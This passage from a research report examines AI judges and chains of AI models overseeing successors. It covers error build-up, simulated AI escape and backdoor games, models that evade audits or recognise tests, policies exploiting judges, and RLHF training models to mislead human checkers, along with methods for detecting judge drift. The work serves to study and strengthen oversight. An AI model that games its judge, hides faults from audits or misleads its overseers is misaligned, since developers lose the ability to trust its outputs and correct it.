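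A cleaner test would start with two base models, A and B, and train a policy and a judge from each. Both judges would first have to reach the same AUC on labelled answers from an unrelated model. Each would then grade both policies' wrong answers. Suppose judge A accepts 40% of policy A's errors and 30% of policy B's, while judge B accepts 35% of policy A's and 45% of policy B's. On average, the judges accept 42.5% of errors from the policy that shares their base model and 32.5% from the other policy, a difference of 10 points. A more lenient judge or a policy with more convincing errors couldn't alone produce this difference, because each judge and each policy counts equally in both averages.

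None of the experiments described here combines matched judges, labelled errors and a crossed comparison of this kind. The best estimates of what common origin adds are therefore indirect, such as the 14 points of extra agreement on wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' larger dataset. These estimates could change once someone controls for skill.

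## Does error build up when each generation of models helps to oversee the next?

If a judge misses the same errors as the model it grades, the model may keep those errors after training. A developer may then use that model to grade, audit or help design its successor, which can inherit the errors. Errors build up if each generation inherits the previous one's errors and adds more new ones than outside checks remove.

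Nobody has measured this balance for real generations of models. Two research groups have modelled chains of AI oversight mathematically, but their results depend heavily on assumptions they could not test.

### How much laboratories already delegate

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though no system could yet design its own successor. That September it published figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the R&D Automation Index. The index rates the company's research and engineering work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

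Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Because at least 64% of the work sits just below the boundary between AL3 and AL4, a rater that scores slightly higher could raise the index a lot without any change in how people and models work together.

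People also check only a tiny part of what the models do. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated system reviews their activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand. If that share and the weekly counts cover the same activity, a person sees about one transcript in every one to two million.

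AI judges also help assess finished models. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Anthropic's recent model cards (the documents that accompany its releases) give several models scores for misaligned behaviour. The scores come from audits built on a toolkit called Petri, and the judge model changes from card to card.

People still review code at Anthropic, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code. That gives the company a reason to delegate more of the reviewing to Claude as well.

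### The case for a chain of trusted models

Delegating oversight to models could be safe if each model only has to check one slightly more capable than itself. People check the first model. Once they trust it, it checks the second, which then checks the third. People never have to assess a system far beyond their own ability, and the overseers improve along with the models they oversee.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) use the term "nested scalable oversight" for having each generation of models help to oversee the next. They relate it to several older proposals for letting weaker systems oversee stronger ones, including iterated amplification, in which a weak expert with AI assistance supervises the training of a stronger model.

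For the argument to hold, the gap between successive models must be small, and each model must also be able to recognise the faults that matter in its successor and must report them. A model that passes its own assessment has not necessarily shown that it can do either, because a model can get better at answering without getting better at judging, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

The main objection is that each generation can pass on errors that none of them detects. Suppose the first model accepts a kind of safety test that gives a reassuring result whether or not the tested model is safe. When it grades the second model's research, it rewards such tests, so the second model learns to write them and accepts them when it grades the third model. Each generation passes its assessment, and the agreement between them looks like evidence that the tests are sound.

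Shared training data can have the same effect without any grading. Subliminal learning is another possible route between closely related models.

A more capable successor might also notice the flaw, though greater capability can produce new mistakes too. The objection therefore shows that the outcome depends on how many old errors pass from one generation to the next, not that errors must accumulate.

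### A simple recursion

An illustrative formula, which is not fitted to any data, makes this dependence explicit:

next error = a × current error + d.

Here, "error" means the share of faulty work that the current overseer accepts. The number a is the proportion of this error that carries over to the next overseer, and d is the new error that each generation adds, perhaps because it works on tasks that nobody has learned to grade.

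If a is below 1, error settles at d/(1 − a). With d = 0.02 and a = 0.8, it settles at 0.10, where each generation removes a fifth of the old error, or two percentage points, and adds two points of its own. With the same d and a = 1, no old error is removed, so error grows by 0.02 a generation. The table starts from an overseer with no errors.

| a | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
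|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% | Settles at 4% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 8.9% | Settles at 10% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 4.0% | 10% | 20% | Grows by 2 points a generation |
| 1.1 | 2% | 4.2% | 12% | 32% | Grows faster each time |

The error rates of the first two generations give little indication of whether error will level off or keep growing. After two generations, an error rate that will eventually level off at 10% is 3.6%, and one that will keep growing is 4.0%. A test on 1,000 faulty outputs has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points at this level, which is too large to distinguish the two.

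Two things determine a:

a = inheritance × (1 − outside correction).

If a new overseer inherits all of its predecessor's errors and outside checks remove a fifth of them, then *a*, the multiplier on error carried into the next generation, is 0.8. If it inherits only half, the same checks bring *a* down to 0.4. Inheritance could exceed 1, because training against a judge can make a policy concentrate on the errors the judge misses. If inheritance were 1.25, outside checks would have to remove a fifth of the error to keep *a* at 1.

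A check provides outside correction only if it can catch errors that the chain of models misses. Human experts, program tests and physical experiments may do this. A language model from outside the chain may help less than expected, since even unrelated models share many errors.

The experiments that come closest to measuring a train a judge together with its policy. They repeatedly retrain one model, usually a small one, over a few rounds or months. A real successor may be larger, learn from newer data and receive fresh human feedback, all of which could lower inheritance. So neither the declines nor the improvements in those experiments give a value of a for successive commercial models.

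The recursion also treats *a* and *d* as fixed. But an overseer that makes more errors may correct fewer of its successor's errors, so *a* would increase as error increases.

### Will outside correction keep up?

*Loss of Oversight* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines whether developers will be able to keep auditing and monitoring their models. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature, and added their own analysis. They concluded that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken unless someone intervenes.

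This is a forecast. In its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, partly because current models reason in readable text, have a limited ability to game tests, and represent information internally in ways that people can partly interpret. Future models may lack these properties. The team identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and some are already visible. For example, models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, which makes audits less informative.

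Several of these changes would affect AI overseers as well as human ones. Taylor notes in an online summary that AI systems increasingly monitor the written reasoning of other AI systems, so the team counted failures by AI monitors as a threat to this oversight. If later models reasoned in a form that neither people nor earlier models could read, each overseer in a chain of models would have less evidence for judging the next model.

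The institute warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, and to choose sources that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those they train against. In a chain of models that help oversee their successors, this would protect outside correction from errors that the models have learned to hide.

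The study's likelihood ratings are judgements, with "likely" meaning a 55% to 75% chance that a problem will reach the stated severity before AI research is fully automated. The experts disagreed about important points, including whether models will move to unreadable reasoning and whether artificial tests for misaligned behaviour are informative. The study supports the concern that outside correction may weaken, but it doesn't estimate how much error one generation passes to the next.

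Faster development could add to the pressure. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

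Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had said only that it might be about to cross it.

If faster progress means more frequent generations, people have less time to check each one. If a is 1, doubling the number of generations a year also doubles the new error a year. Faster progress could instead mean larger steps between generations, which would make each successor harder for its predecessor to assess.

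METR's work also shows what outside review can contribute. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before fully automating it. The later assessment found such a speed-up.

But outsiders can correct only the errors they have enough information to find. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers advance faster. Other researchers therefore can't fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which could help outsiders correct its errors if the evaluators are free to report what they find.

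### How far could a chain reach?

Engels and colleagues tried to quantify nested oversight by having language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge hears two models defend opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program. In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping, while a third model narrates and decides the outcome.

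They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A player has a 50% chance of beating an equally rated opponent and about a 9% chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then estimated how each role's rating changes with general ability, measured by a model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. They assumed that a model needs some minimum ability before it can play, and that its rating then rises linearly with ability until it reaches a ceiling.

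The results differed between games. On one set of Debate questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attacker more than the overseer because stronger attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues model a chain by dividing the ability gap between the first overseer and the final model into n equal steps. Every step must succeed, so they multiply the probabilities of success at each step. Suppose that overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, that each point of general ability adds one point to the rating in either role, and that the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer.

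| Steps in the chain | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are individually less likely to fail, but using more of them adds more chances to fail. Here four steps are best, and the chain still fails two times out of three. In games that strongly favour the overseer, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap. If overseers have no advantage over opponents of equal ability, a single step is best.

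Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their games and the best number of steps to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points more capable than the first overseer. It was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The chances were generally lower for larger capability gaps.

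The ratings come from data, but no experiment ran a whole chain. The calculation assumes that a model its overseer successfully checks becomes a trusted overseer with the full skill its rating implies. This rules out the model inheriting a small fault that makes its later verdicts slightly worse. The calculation finds a best number of steps by multiplying probabilities under this assumption, so it doesn't show how gradual errors build up.

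Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real oversight steps may depend on one another in ways that compound or reduce errors. They also had to instruct their models to deceive. Their simple games may not represent the work of overseeing AI research.

The formula for repeated use has a similar limit. If each use of a chain carries an independent 10% risk of permanent failure, the chance of avoiding failure drops below half after seven uses. Repeating even a fairly reliable process can therefore be risky, but the 10% is only an example, and the risk may change as overseers and models change.

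### Errors that reproduce

In EleutherAI's model (2026), faults can persist from one generation to the next. The model tracks the cooperative and uncooperative shares of the AI work that goes into building later AI. Work counts as uncooperative if sufficiently good later audits would flag it and it tends to pass the same behaviour on to successors. This category is broader than a judge's errors and includes deliberate evasion.

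Uncooperative work comes from two sources. Some arises by accident from cooperative work, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and some comes from existing uncooperative work reproducing itself. Developers can stop either kind only if they first detect it and then fix it. Once human work has become a negligible part of the total, the uncooperative share u moves towards

(1 − f) × [k(1 − u) + ru] / F.

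Here f is the proportion of uncooperative behaviour that developers have fixed, k is the leakage rate, and r is how well uncooperative work reproduces compared with cooperative work. F, which stays close to 1, is total production after developers discard some flagged work.

EleutherAI's central estimates are a starting share of 5%, a leakage rate of 0.062, equal reproduction (r = 1), and fixes for about 28% of uncooperative behaviour. If the 28% stayed constant, a would be about 0.70 and d about 0.047 in the recursion, and the share would settle at about 16%.

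In the full model, the level of error settles at about 25%. As uncooperative work grows, it produces more ways to evade detection and leaves less cooperative work to improve monitoring. The proportion of error that gets corrected falls to about 19%, which raises a to about 0.79 and d to about 0.052. So more than a third of the final level arises because error makes further error harder to correct.

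EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. Several changes would bring the long-run share below that line:

- about half as much leakage;
- uncooperative work that reproduces at less than 70% of the cooperative rate;
- about three times as much monitoring;
- fixing known problems about six times as fast.

Faster fixing alone can't bring the share much below 8%, because developers can't fix what they haven't detected. But somewhat more leakage or better reproduction could let uncooperative work take over completely. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random, 35% of the simulated futures ended well.

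The 25% figure is therefore not a reliable forecast. Its best-supported input is the rate of misbehaviour that companies observe, which EleutherAI puts at 2.5% based on OpenAI's monitoring and Google DeepMind's audits. EleutherAI then assumes that monitoring catches half of all misbehaviour (the plausible range is 30% to 90%), which gives the starting share of 5%. No one has measured reproduction directly. EleutherAI calculated leakage by assuming that today's misbehaviour is roughly in balance with today's corrections, and then assumed that AI systems will leak at the same rate as people.

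The most consequential simplification is to treat all present misbehaviour as self-propagating. EleutherAI says this isn't true today but expects it to become closer to true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour is self-propagating, the long-run share is about 1.5%.

Some conclusions also follow from the form of the equations. The starting level and the quality of early human work don't affect the long-run result, for the same reason that the starting error fades in the recursion when a is below 1. Failure is usually gradual because the model holds most of its rates constant, but a sudden jump in leakage would cause a sudden failure. The model also leaves out false alarms and any policy response to rising misbehaviour, so it can't show the drawbacks of more intensive oversight or whether developers would react in time.

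### What the model cards reveal about inheritance

Anthropic's model cards provide some data on real generations. EleutherAI compared models within each of five cards, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5, and found that known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. This suggests that developers can correct the faults their audits detect, which would keep *a* low for those faults. But an AI judge scored the misbehaviour, and the scores would also fall if newer models had learned to make the same faults less visible to such a judge.

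A second pattern is that an unchanged model's misbehaviour score tends to rise across successive cards. EleutherAI takes this as evidence that newer audits find problems that older ones missed, as its own model predicts. If so, later overseers can catch some of the errors that earlier ones let through, as the hopeful argument requires.

A stricter judge would produce the same rise even if it were no better at telling good behaviour from bad. The test scenarios changed as well as the judges, and EleutherAI read the scores off bar charts with the help of two AI models. Separating better detection from greater strictness would require trusted labels for the behaviour in these audits. Even then, the comparison would leave out faults that every generation of judges misses, and a is likely to be highest for those faults.

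## How can a developer detect that a judge is failing?

A developer needs two measurements. The first is to have the judge regrade a fixed set of labelled answers, called an anchor set, to see whether its grades have changed. This requires no new labels, but it can't reveal that an unchanged judge is accepting more and more of the policy's new mistakes. To detect that, the developer also has to label a fresh sample of the policy's latest answers and compare those labels with the judge's grades. When the policy makes few mistakes, each check may require thousands of fresh labels.

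### Anchor sets

A developer chooses the anchor items and their labels before training or monitoring begins, keeps them out of training, and has the current judge regrade them at intervals. Because the items and labels never change, if the judge's scores on them shift by more than their usual random variation, something about the judge must have changed, such as its weights, prompt or settings. The policy's new answers can't affect the result, because the anchor set contains none of them.

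Anchors are useful even to developers who never train their judge. Many of them rent a judge from another company, which can replace the model without notice. If a chatbot's scores then fall, either the chatbot has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a monitoring system designed to distinguish these two causes.

In Li's system, a cheap judge scores every answer and a stronger judge scores a sample of them, 30% in the main experiments. One test checks these scores for a fall in quality on any topic. A separate test checks the stronger judge's grades on a set of 200 anchors. After every fifth answer, the software picks an anchor at random for the stronger judge to grade again.

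If y is the judge's score for the anchor and h is the human label, both between 0 and 1, the test uses the gap

g = (y − h + 1) / 2.

The gap is 0.5 when the judge and the label agree, and higher when the judge is more generous. Before monitoring starts, Li averages the gap over all the anchors to get a baseline, g₀. The alarm goes off only when the gap departs from this baseline, so a judge that was always a little more generous than people doesn't trigger it.

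### A test that a developer can check at any time

A developer monitoring a judge wants to check the results after every reading and act as soon as something is wrong. Ordinary significance tests aren't designed for repeated checks. A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single check, and over 27 independent checks the chance of at least one false alarm is 75%.

According to Li, the usual industry practice is to compare the most recent readings with the baseline and repeat the test at the 5% level whenever a new reading arrives. Li found that this rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

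Li's own test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the judge has become more generous. Each reading multiplies the money by

1 + λ(g − g₀),

where λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier readings. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals g₀ on average, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is then at most 1%, however often anyone looks. If the judge has become more generous, the money tends to grow. A second gambler bets that the judge has become stricter.

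One of Li's datasets has five grading criteria, with two bets on each. The alarm goes off when any of the ten bets reaches 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% over the whole monitoring period. The false alarm rate in Li's unchanged streams was 3%.

If the judge's scores rise by 0.1, g rises by 0.05. With λ = 1 and no random variation, each reading then multiplies the money by 1.05, so the money reaches 100 after 95 readings. At one reading for every five answers, the alarm goes off about 475 answers after the change.

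The guarantee requires an exact baseline. Li stored the original judge's scores and reused them, so the baseline had no sampling error. A live judge may score the same answer slightly differently each time. A developer would then need to have the judge grade every anchor several times at the start, and the guarantee would hold only approximately.

### Has the judge changed, or the system?

A stricter judge also lowers the scores of the system it monitors, so both alarms may go off, and the system alarm may go off first. Under Li's rule, the developer therefore blames the judge if the anchor alarm goes off before the system alarm or within a set number of answers after it, and blames the system if the anchor alarm has not gone off by then.

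Li tested the rule on human-rated chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and human-rated summaries from TL;DR. Each condition had 60 runs of 1,200 answers, with a change after the 300th answer in each run.

To test a version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on almost every criterion. The anchor test raised an alarm in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2, typically about 500 answers after the change. Two of those alarms apparently came too early, because Li counts only 58 detections when comparing the test with other methods. On TL;DR, the test detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one reading for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The rule never attributed the version change to the system, but this was an easy case because a judge that gives higher scores can't set off an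 alarm for falling scores.

Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a stricter grading prompt was a harder test, because it lowered the scores that the system alarm depends on. The judge changed in all 120 runs on each dataset, and in half of them the system also got worse. When Li gave the anchors 300 extra answers, the rule blamed the judge in 110 runs on HelpSteer2 and all 120 on TL;DR, where the new prompt lowered scores more. With 50 extra answers, it blamed the judge in 91 of the HelpSteer2 runs.

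Li counts blaming the judge as correct even when the system has also got worse, reasoning that nobody can trust a judge's alarm about the system once the judge itself has changed. The developer still has to repair the judge and then recheck the system.

Too few anchors can be worse than none, because they can support the wrong conclusion. In another experiment, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used 50 anchors, with one reading for every 20 answers. The rule attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR, although only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors and a reading every five answers, this error occurred in none of the HelpSteer2 runs and five of the TL;DR runs.

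All of these changes were sudden, and none came from training. A judge that trains together with the policy may change a little at every step, and some of that change is intended. Li's test would also need more anchors to find a change confined to one topic, because it pools all topics. If people's standards change, someone has to redo the old labels.

### A judge can get worse without changing its average

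Li's test responds only to changes in the judge's average score, so the human labels matter less than they seem to. The average gap depends on that score and the average label, and the average label never changes.

Suppose the 1,000 answers from the earlier example are the anchors. The judge accepts 665 of the 700 correct answers and 30 of the 300 wrong ones, 695 in all. If it later accepts 560 correct answers and 135 wrong ones, it still accepts 695. Li's test would miss this change, although discrimination has fallen from 0.85 to 0.35. Conversely, the test would flag a judge that had become more lenient but ranked the answers as well as before, or one that had improved and now gave good answers higher scores.

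A judge's average score can stay almost the same while many of its individual scores change. In Li's data, the version change moved the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 by less than 0.01, yet the old and new judges gave the same score to only 70% of the answers. The disagreement doesn't show that the new judge was worse, but if it was, a developer couldn't have detected it from the average alone.

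A developer can fix this by using the anchors' labels to calculate the true-positive rate, false-positive rate and AUC each time. They could also run the betting test separately on the correct and the wrong anchors. In the example, the test would then detect both that the judge accepts fewer correct answers and that it accepts more wrong ones.

### When the outputs change and the judge doesn't

Li uses "judge drift" to mean a change in the judge. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the same term for a fixed judge that loses agreement with people because the cases it grades have changed, for example because users behave differently. A report of "no judge drift" can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other.

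Anchor sets can't detect drift in the *PromptOps* sense. Zhou's frozen judge would have scored the same on an anchor set before and after the policy's training, even though it accepted far more of the policy's wrong answers afterwards.

To detect this, the developer needs a current-output sample. They draw answers at random from the latest version of the policy, get labels from a source independent of the judge, such as an answer key or human experts, and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. The measures are the same as for the anchors. Because the sample also shows how often the policy is right, it gives the judge–truth gap.

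How the policy produces these answers can change the result. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, but a developer can make them always choose the most likely word. Wang did this on held-out problems and found that a Qwen2.5 3B judge went from accepting 57% of the answers to accepting 91%, with no detectable gain in the answers' accuracy. But when the policies trained against this judge chose words with some randomness, their accuracy rose after 50 steps, by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 points for the larger one. The policies had become more likely to give the answers that were already their first choice.

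A developer who looked only at randomly chosen answers would therefore have seen real improvement, while one who looked only at first choices would have seen none. Developers should sample with the same settings as training when they check the rewards, and with the settings its users will have when they check a finished model. If the settings change between samples, the developer can't tell whether a difference comes from training.

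### Reading the two results together

The table shows what a developer can conclude from the judge's discrimination on the anchors and on current outputs, compared with earlier measurements.

| | Stable on current outputs | Falling on current outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable on anchors | No sign of a loss, though the judge may still have blind spots that it had from the start | The judge hasn't detectably changed, but the policy now produces outputs that it grades badly |
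| Falling on anchors | The judge has changed but still grades current outputs as well as before, so the anchors may no longer represent the task | The judge has got worse, and a change in the outputs may have added to the loss |

If the judge and the policy shared a blind spot from the start, the judge would do poorly at telling good outputs from bad ones in the first sample of the policy's current outputs, provided the source of the labels doesn't have the same blind spot.

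If a judge's results fall only on the anchors, the judge may have adapted to the policy's style. Wu and colleagues suggested this explanation when their co-trained judge's agreement with human rankings declined. The loss may be harmless while the judge grades only this policy, but it's a reason not to use the judge for anything else.

When both results fall, the developer can separate the causes by having a saved copy of the original judge grade the current outputs. Suppose the discrimination scores are as follows:

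| | Anchors | Current outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Current judge | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The original judge would have dropped to 0.50 on the new outputs, so going back to it would recover only 0.15 of the 0.50 lost. The rest would have been lost even if the judge had never changed. This comparison needs no new labels, but it needs the original judge, which the provider may have withdrawn if the developer was renting it.

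### How many labels does it take?

Suppose a developer wants to notice if the judge's false-positive rate rises from 10% to 20%. For two independent samples, the number of wrong answers needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With rates of 10% and 20%, n is 196.

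The developer doesn't know in advance which outputs are wrong, so finding 196 wrong ones takes about 3,900 labels each time if 5% of outputs are wrong.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Labels to detect a rise from 10% to 20% | Labels to detect a rise from 10% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 13,600 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 6,800 |
| 30% | 650 | 2,300 |
| 80% | 245 | 850 |

Checking the judge therefore takes the most work when the policy is good, which is also when false positives distort the pass rate least. A developer might reasonably accept a less sensitive check in that case, unless the rare errors are serious, such as security flaws in code.

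Large failures can be detected with far fewer labelled outputs. Detecting a rise like the one Zhou measured, from 65% to 89%, takes about 45 wrong answers. If the policy is wrong 80% of the time, as Zhou's was, a developer would need to label about 55 outputs to find that many.

Labeling only the outputs that the judge accepts doesn't necessarily take fewer labels, even though those outputs contain the errors it missed. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and that the judge accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. Then only 50 of the 9,075 accepted outputs are wrong, or 0.55%. If the false-positive rate doubles to 20%, this share rises to 1.1%, and detecting the difference takes about 4,300 labels, slightly more than before.

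Anchors, a fixed set of answers with known labels, avoid most of this cost. The developer pays for the labels only once and can choose a set in which half the answers are wrong. The comparison is also more precise because the judge grades the same answers each time. If the judge's false-positive rate on the anchors rises from 10% to 20%, and it still accepts every wrong answer it accepted before, about 80 wrong answers are enough to detect the rise.

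### Monitoring in practice

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of current outputs at Netflix. A language model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and judges check them against three criteria. If an explanation fails, the model gets the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. The system drops explanations that still fail.

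Each week, human raters label about 300 explanations. The sample includes explanations that passed on the first attempt, those that passed after revision and those the system dropped, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority decides its label. The judge and each rater are scored on their agreement with the majority. If the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, the system raises an alert.

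This standard allows the judge more error when raters disagree more. That is fair if the explanations are hard to assess, but too lenient if the raters are careless. With only three raters, the standard deviation is also very uncertain.

The judge stayed within the limit in every week of a five-week test, so Kong and colleagues never had to use their procedure for retuning it. The samples could have missed a moderate decline. If 100 of the 300 explanations were bad, comparing two weeks would reliably detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 10% to about 25%, but not a much smaller rise. Combining several weeks would make the comparison more sensitive but would delay the warning.

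Reading the explanations also revealed problems that the agreement scores did not show. Some explanations matched stand-up specials on labels such as genre but ignored their very different cultural contexts. Others met every criterion but were still confusing. The raters and the judge used the same faulty criteria, so their agreement could stay high.

Kong and colleagues treat a sustained fall in the first-draft pass rate as a sign that the writing model has got worse. A stricter judge would cause the same fall, so they would need the weekly labels to be sure.

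If an answer key exists, a developer can check every output. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, in which the company FuturixAI tests its own judge, did this for all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training on mathematics problems. The software recorded whether each answer was correct but did not use this in the reward. FuturixAI then grouped the answers by the judge's stated probability that they were correct, and compared each group's average probability with its actual share of correct answers. The average difference, called calibration error, was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for an ordinary judge built on the same base model.

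In a separate run on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge was overconfident. It gave the answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.89, and throughout training it rated only 9% to 10% of the wrong answers as more likely correct than not. But it rated only 65% of the correct answers that way. The run on the full set of problems did not reveal this overconfidence, because the judge's average there was slightly too low. A developer should therefore break the results down by difficulty, because an average over all problems can hide a failure on the hardest ones.

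Other teams train against a judge without any such check. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about scientific documents. The frozen judge, gpt-oss-20b, received the source passage and a rubric, while the policy received only the question. The policy's score on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, but the same judge assigned those scores.

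Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measurements of the judge's reliability and can't rule out that the policy learned to exploit it. The policy probably learned something useful, because it improved by 0.9 to 8.7 points on four benchmarks with answer keys. But those gains don't show how much of the 46-point rise was real. A developer could measure that by having experts label a sample of answers from before and after training.

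### Keeping anchors out of training

If the anchors leak into the judge's training data, the judge may memorise their labels. Its results on the anchors would then stay high even if it had become worse at grading everything else, so the anchors would not reveal the decline.

Leaks can happen through routine maintenance. Netflix adds each week's labelled sample to the data it uses to tune and validate its judge. The sample is a fair test in the week when raters label it, but it can't serve as an anchor set afterwards. Published anchors may end up in the training data of the next version of a rented judge. Even a developer who never trains on the anchors can compromise them by trying many grading prompts and keeping the one that does best on them.

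Research on leaked test questions suggests how large the effect could be, although it concerns models that answer questions, not judges. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on data that included three copies of six benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on them than one trained on clean data. If a judge's anchor results were inflated by that much, they could hide a substantial decline.

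A developer can detect leaked test questions by rewording them. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' accuracy on original test questions and on paraphrases with the same meaning. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorised the questions should do better on the originals. To test the method, they trained models on known amounts of leaked material. They attributed 18.7 points of accuracy to training on the test questions, and found no inflation in a model that had seen only the legitimate training questions.

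A developer could do the same with anchors by rewording the answers without changing whether they are correct. If the judge does clearly better on the original wording, the anchors have probably leaked. It also helps to keep a second set in reserve and use it rarely, since each use could leak it. But secrecy gives only limited protection, because detectors that a developer keeps out of training can also degrade when the policy learns to evade the ones used in training.

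## How can a judge be tested where there is no answer key?

Without an answer key, a developer can test parts of a judge's work, but no existing method shows how well the judge does the whole task. The false-positive rate, discrimination and AUC all require trusted labels. Mathematics problems come with such labels, but long research reports and open-ended advice usually don't, and neither does the question of whether a model has the goals its developers intended. Experts could label some of these tasks, but they may be no better at them than the judge.

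### When experts disagree

On open-ended work, AI judges often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, agreement between two experts marking the same answers was 0.59 on kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and the same experts was 0.61. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with relevant training compared pairs of AI-written research reports. An AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

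These figures would fit an excellent judge, but they would fit just as well if the experts and the judge all tended to pick the more polished report, whether or not it was better. In the first case, if each expert picks the better report 70% of the time and mistakes are independent, two experts would agree 58% of the time, and a judge that was right 95% of the time would agree with each of them 68% of the time. The study used only ten pairs of reports, so the 95% interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%.

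### Training can mislead people too

Human labels may also get worse as a policy trains, for the same reason that a frozen judge's verdicts do. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using rewards from models trained on human judgements. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it if its solution passed the two simplest tests, because people checking programs had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

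Wen and colleagues then paid 35 people to check the story answers, allowing three minutes for each, and 10 students to check the programs, allowing ten minutes for each. The checkers earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training | Share of people's verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
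| Stories, general preference model | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
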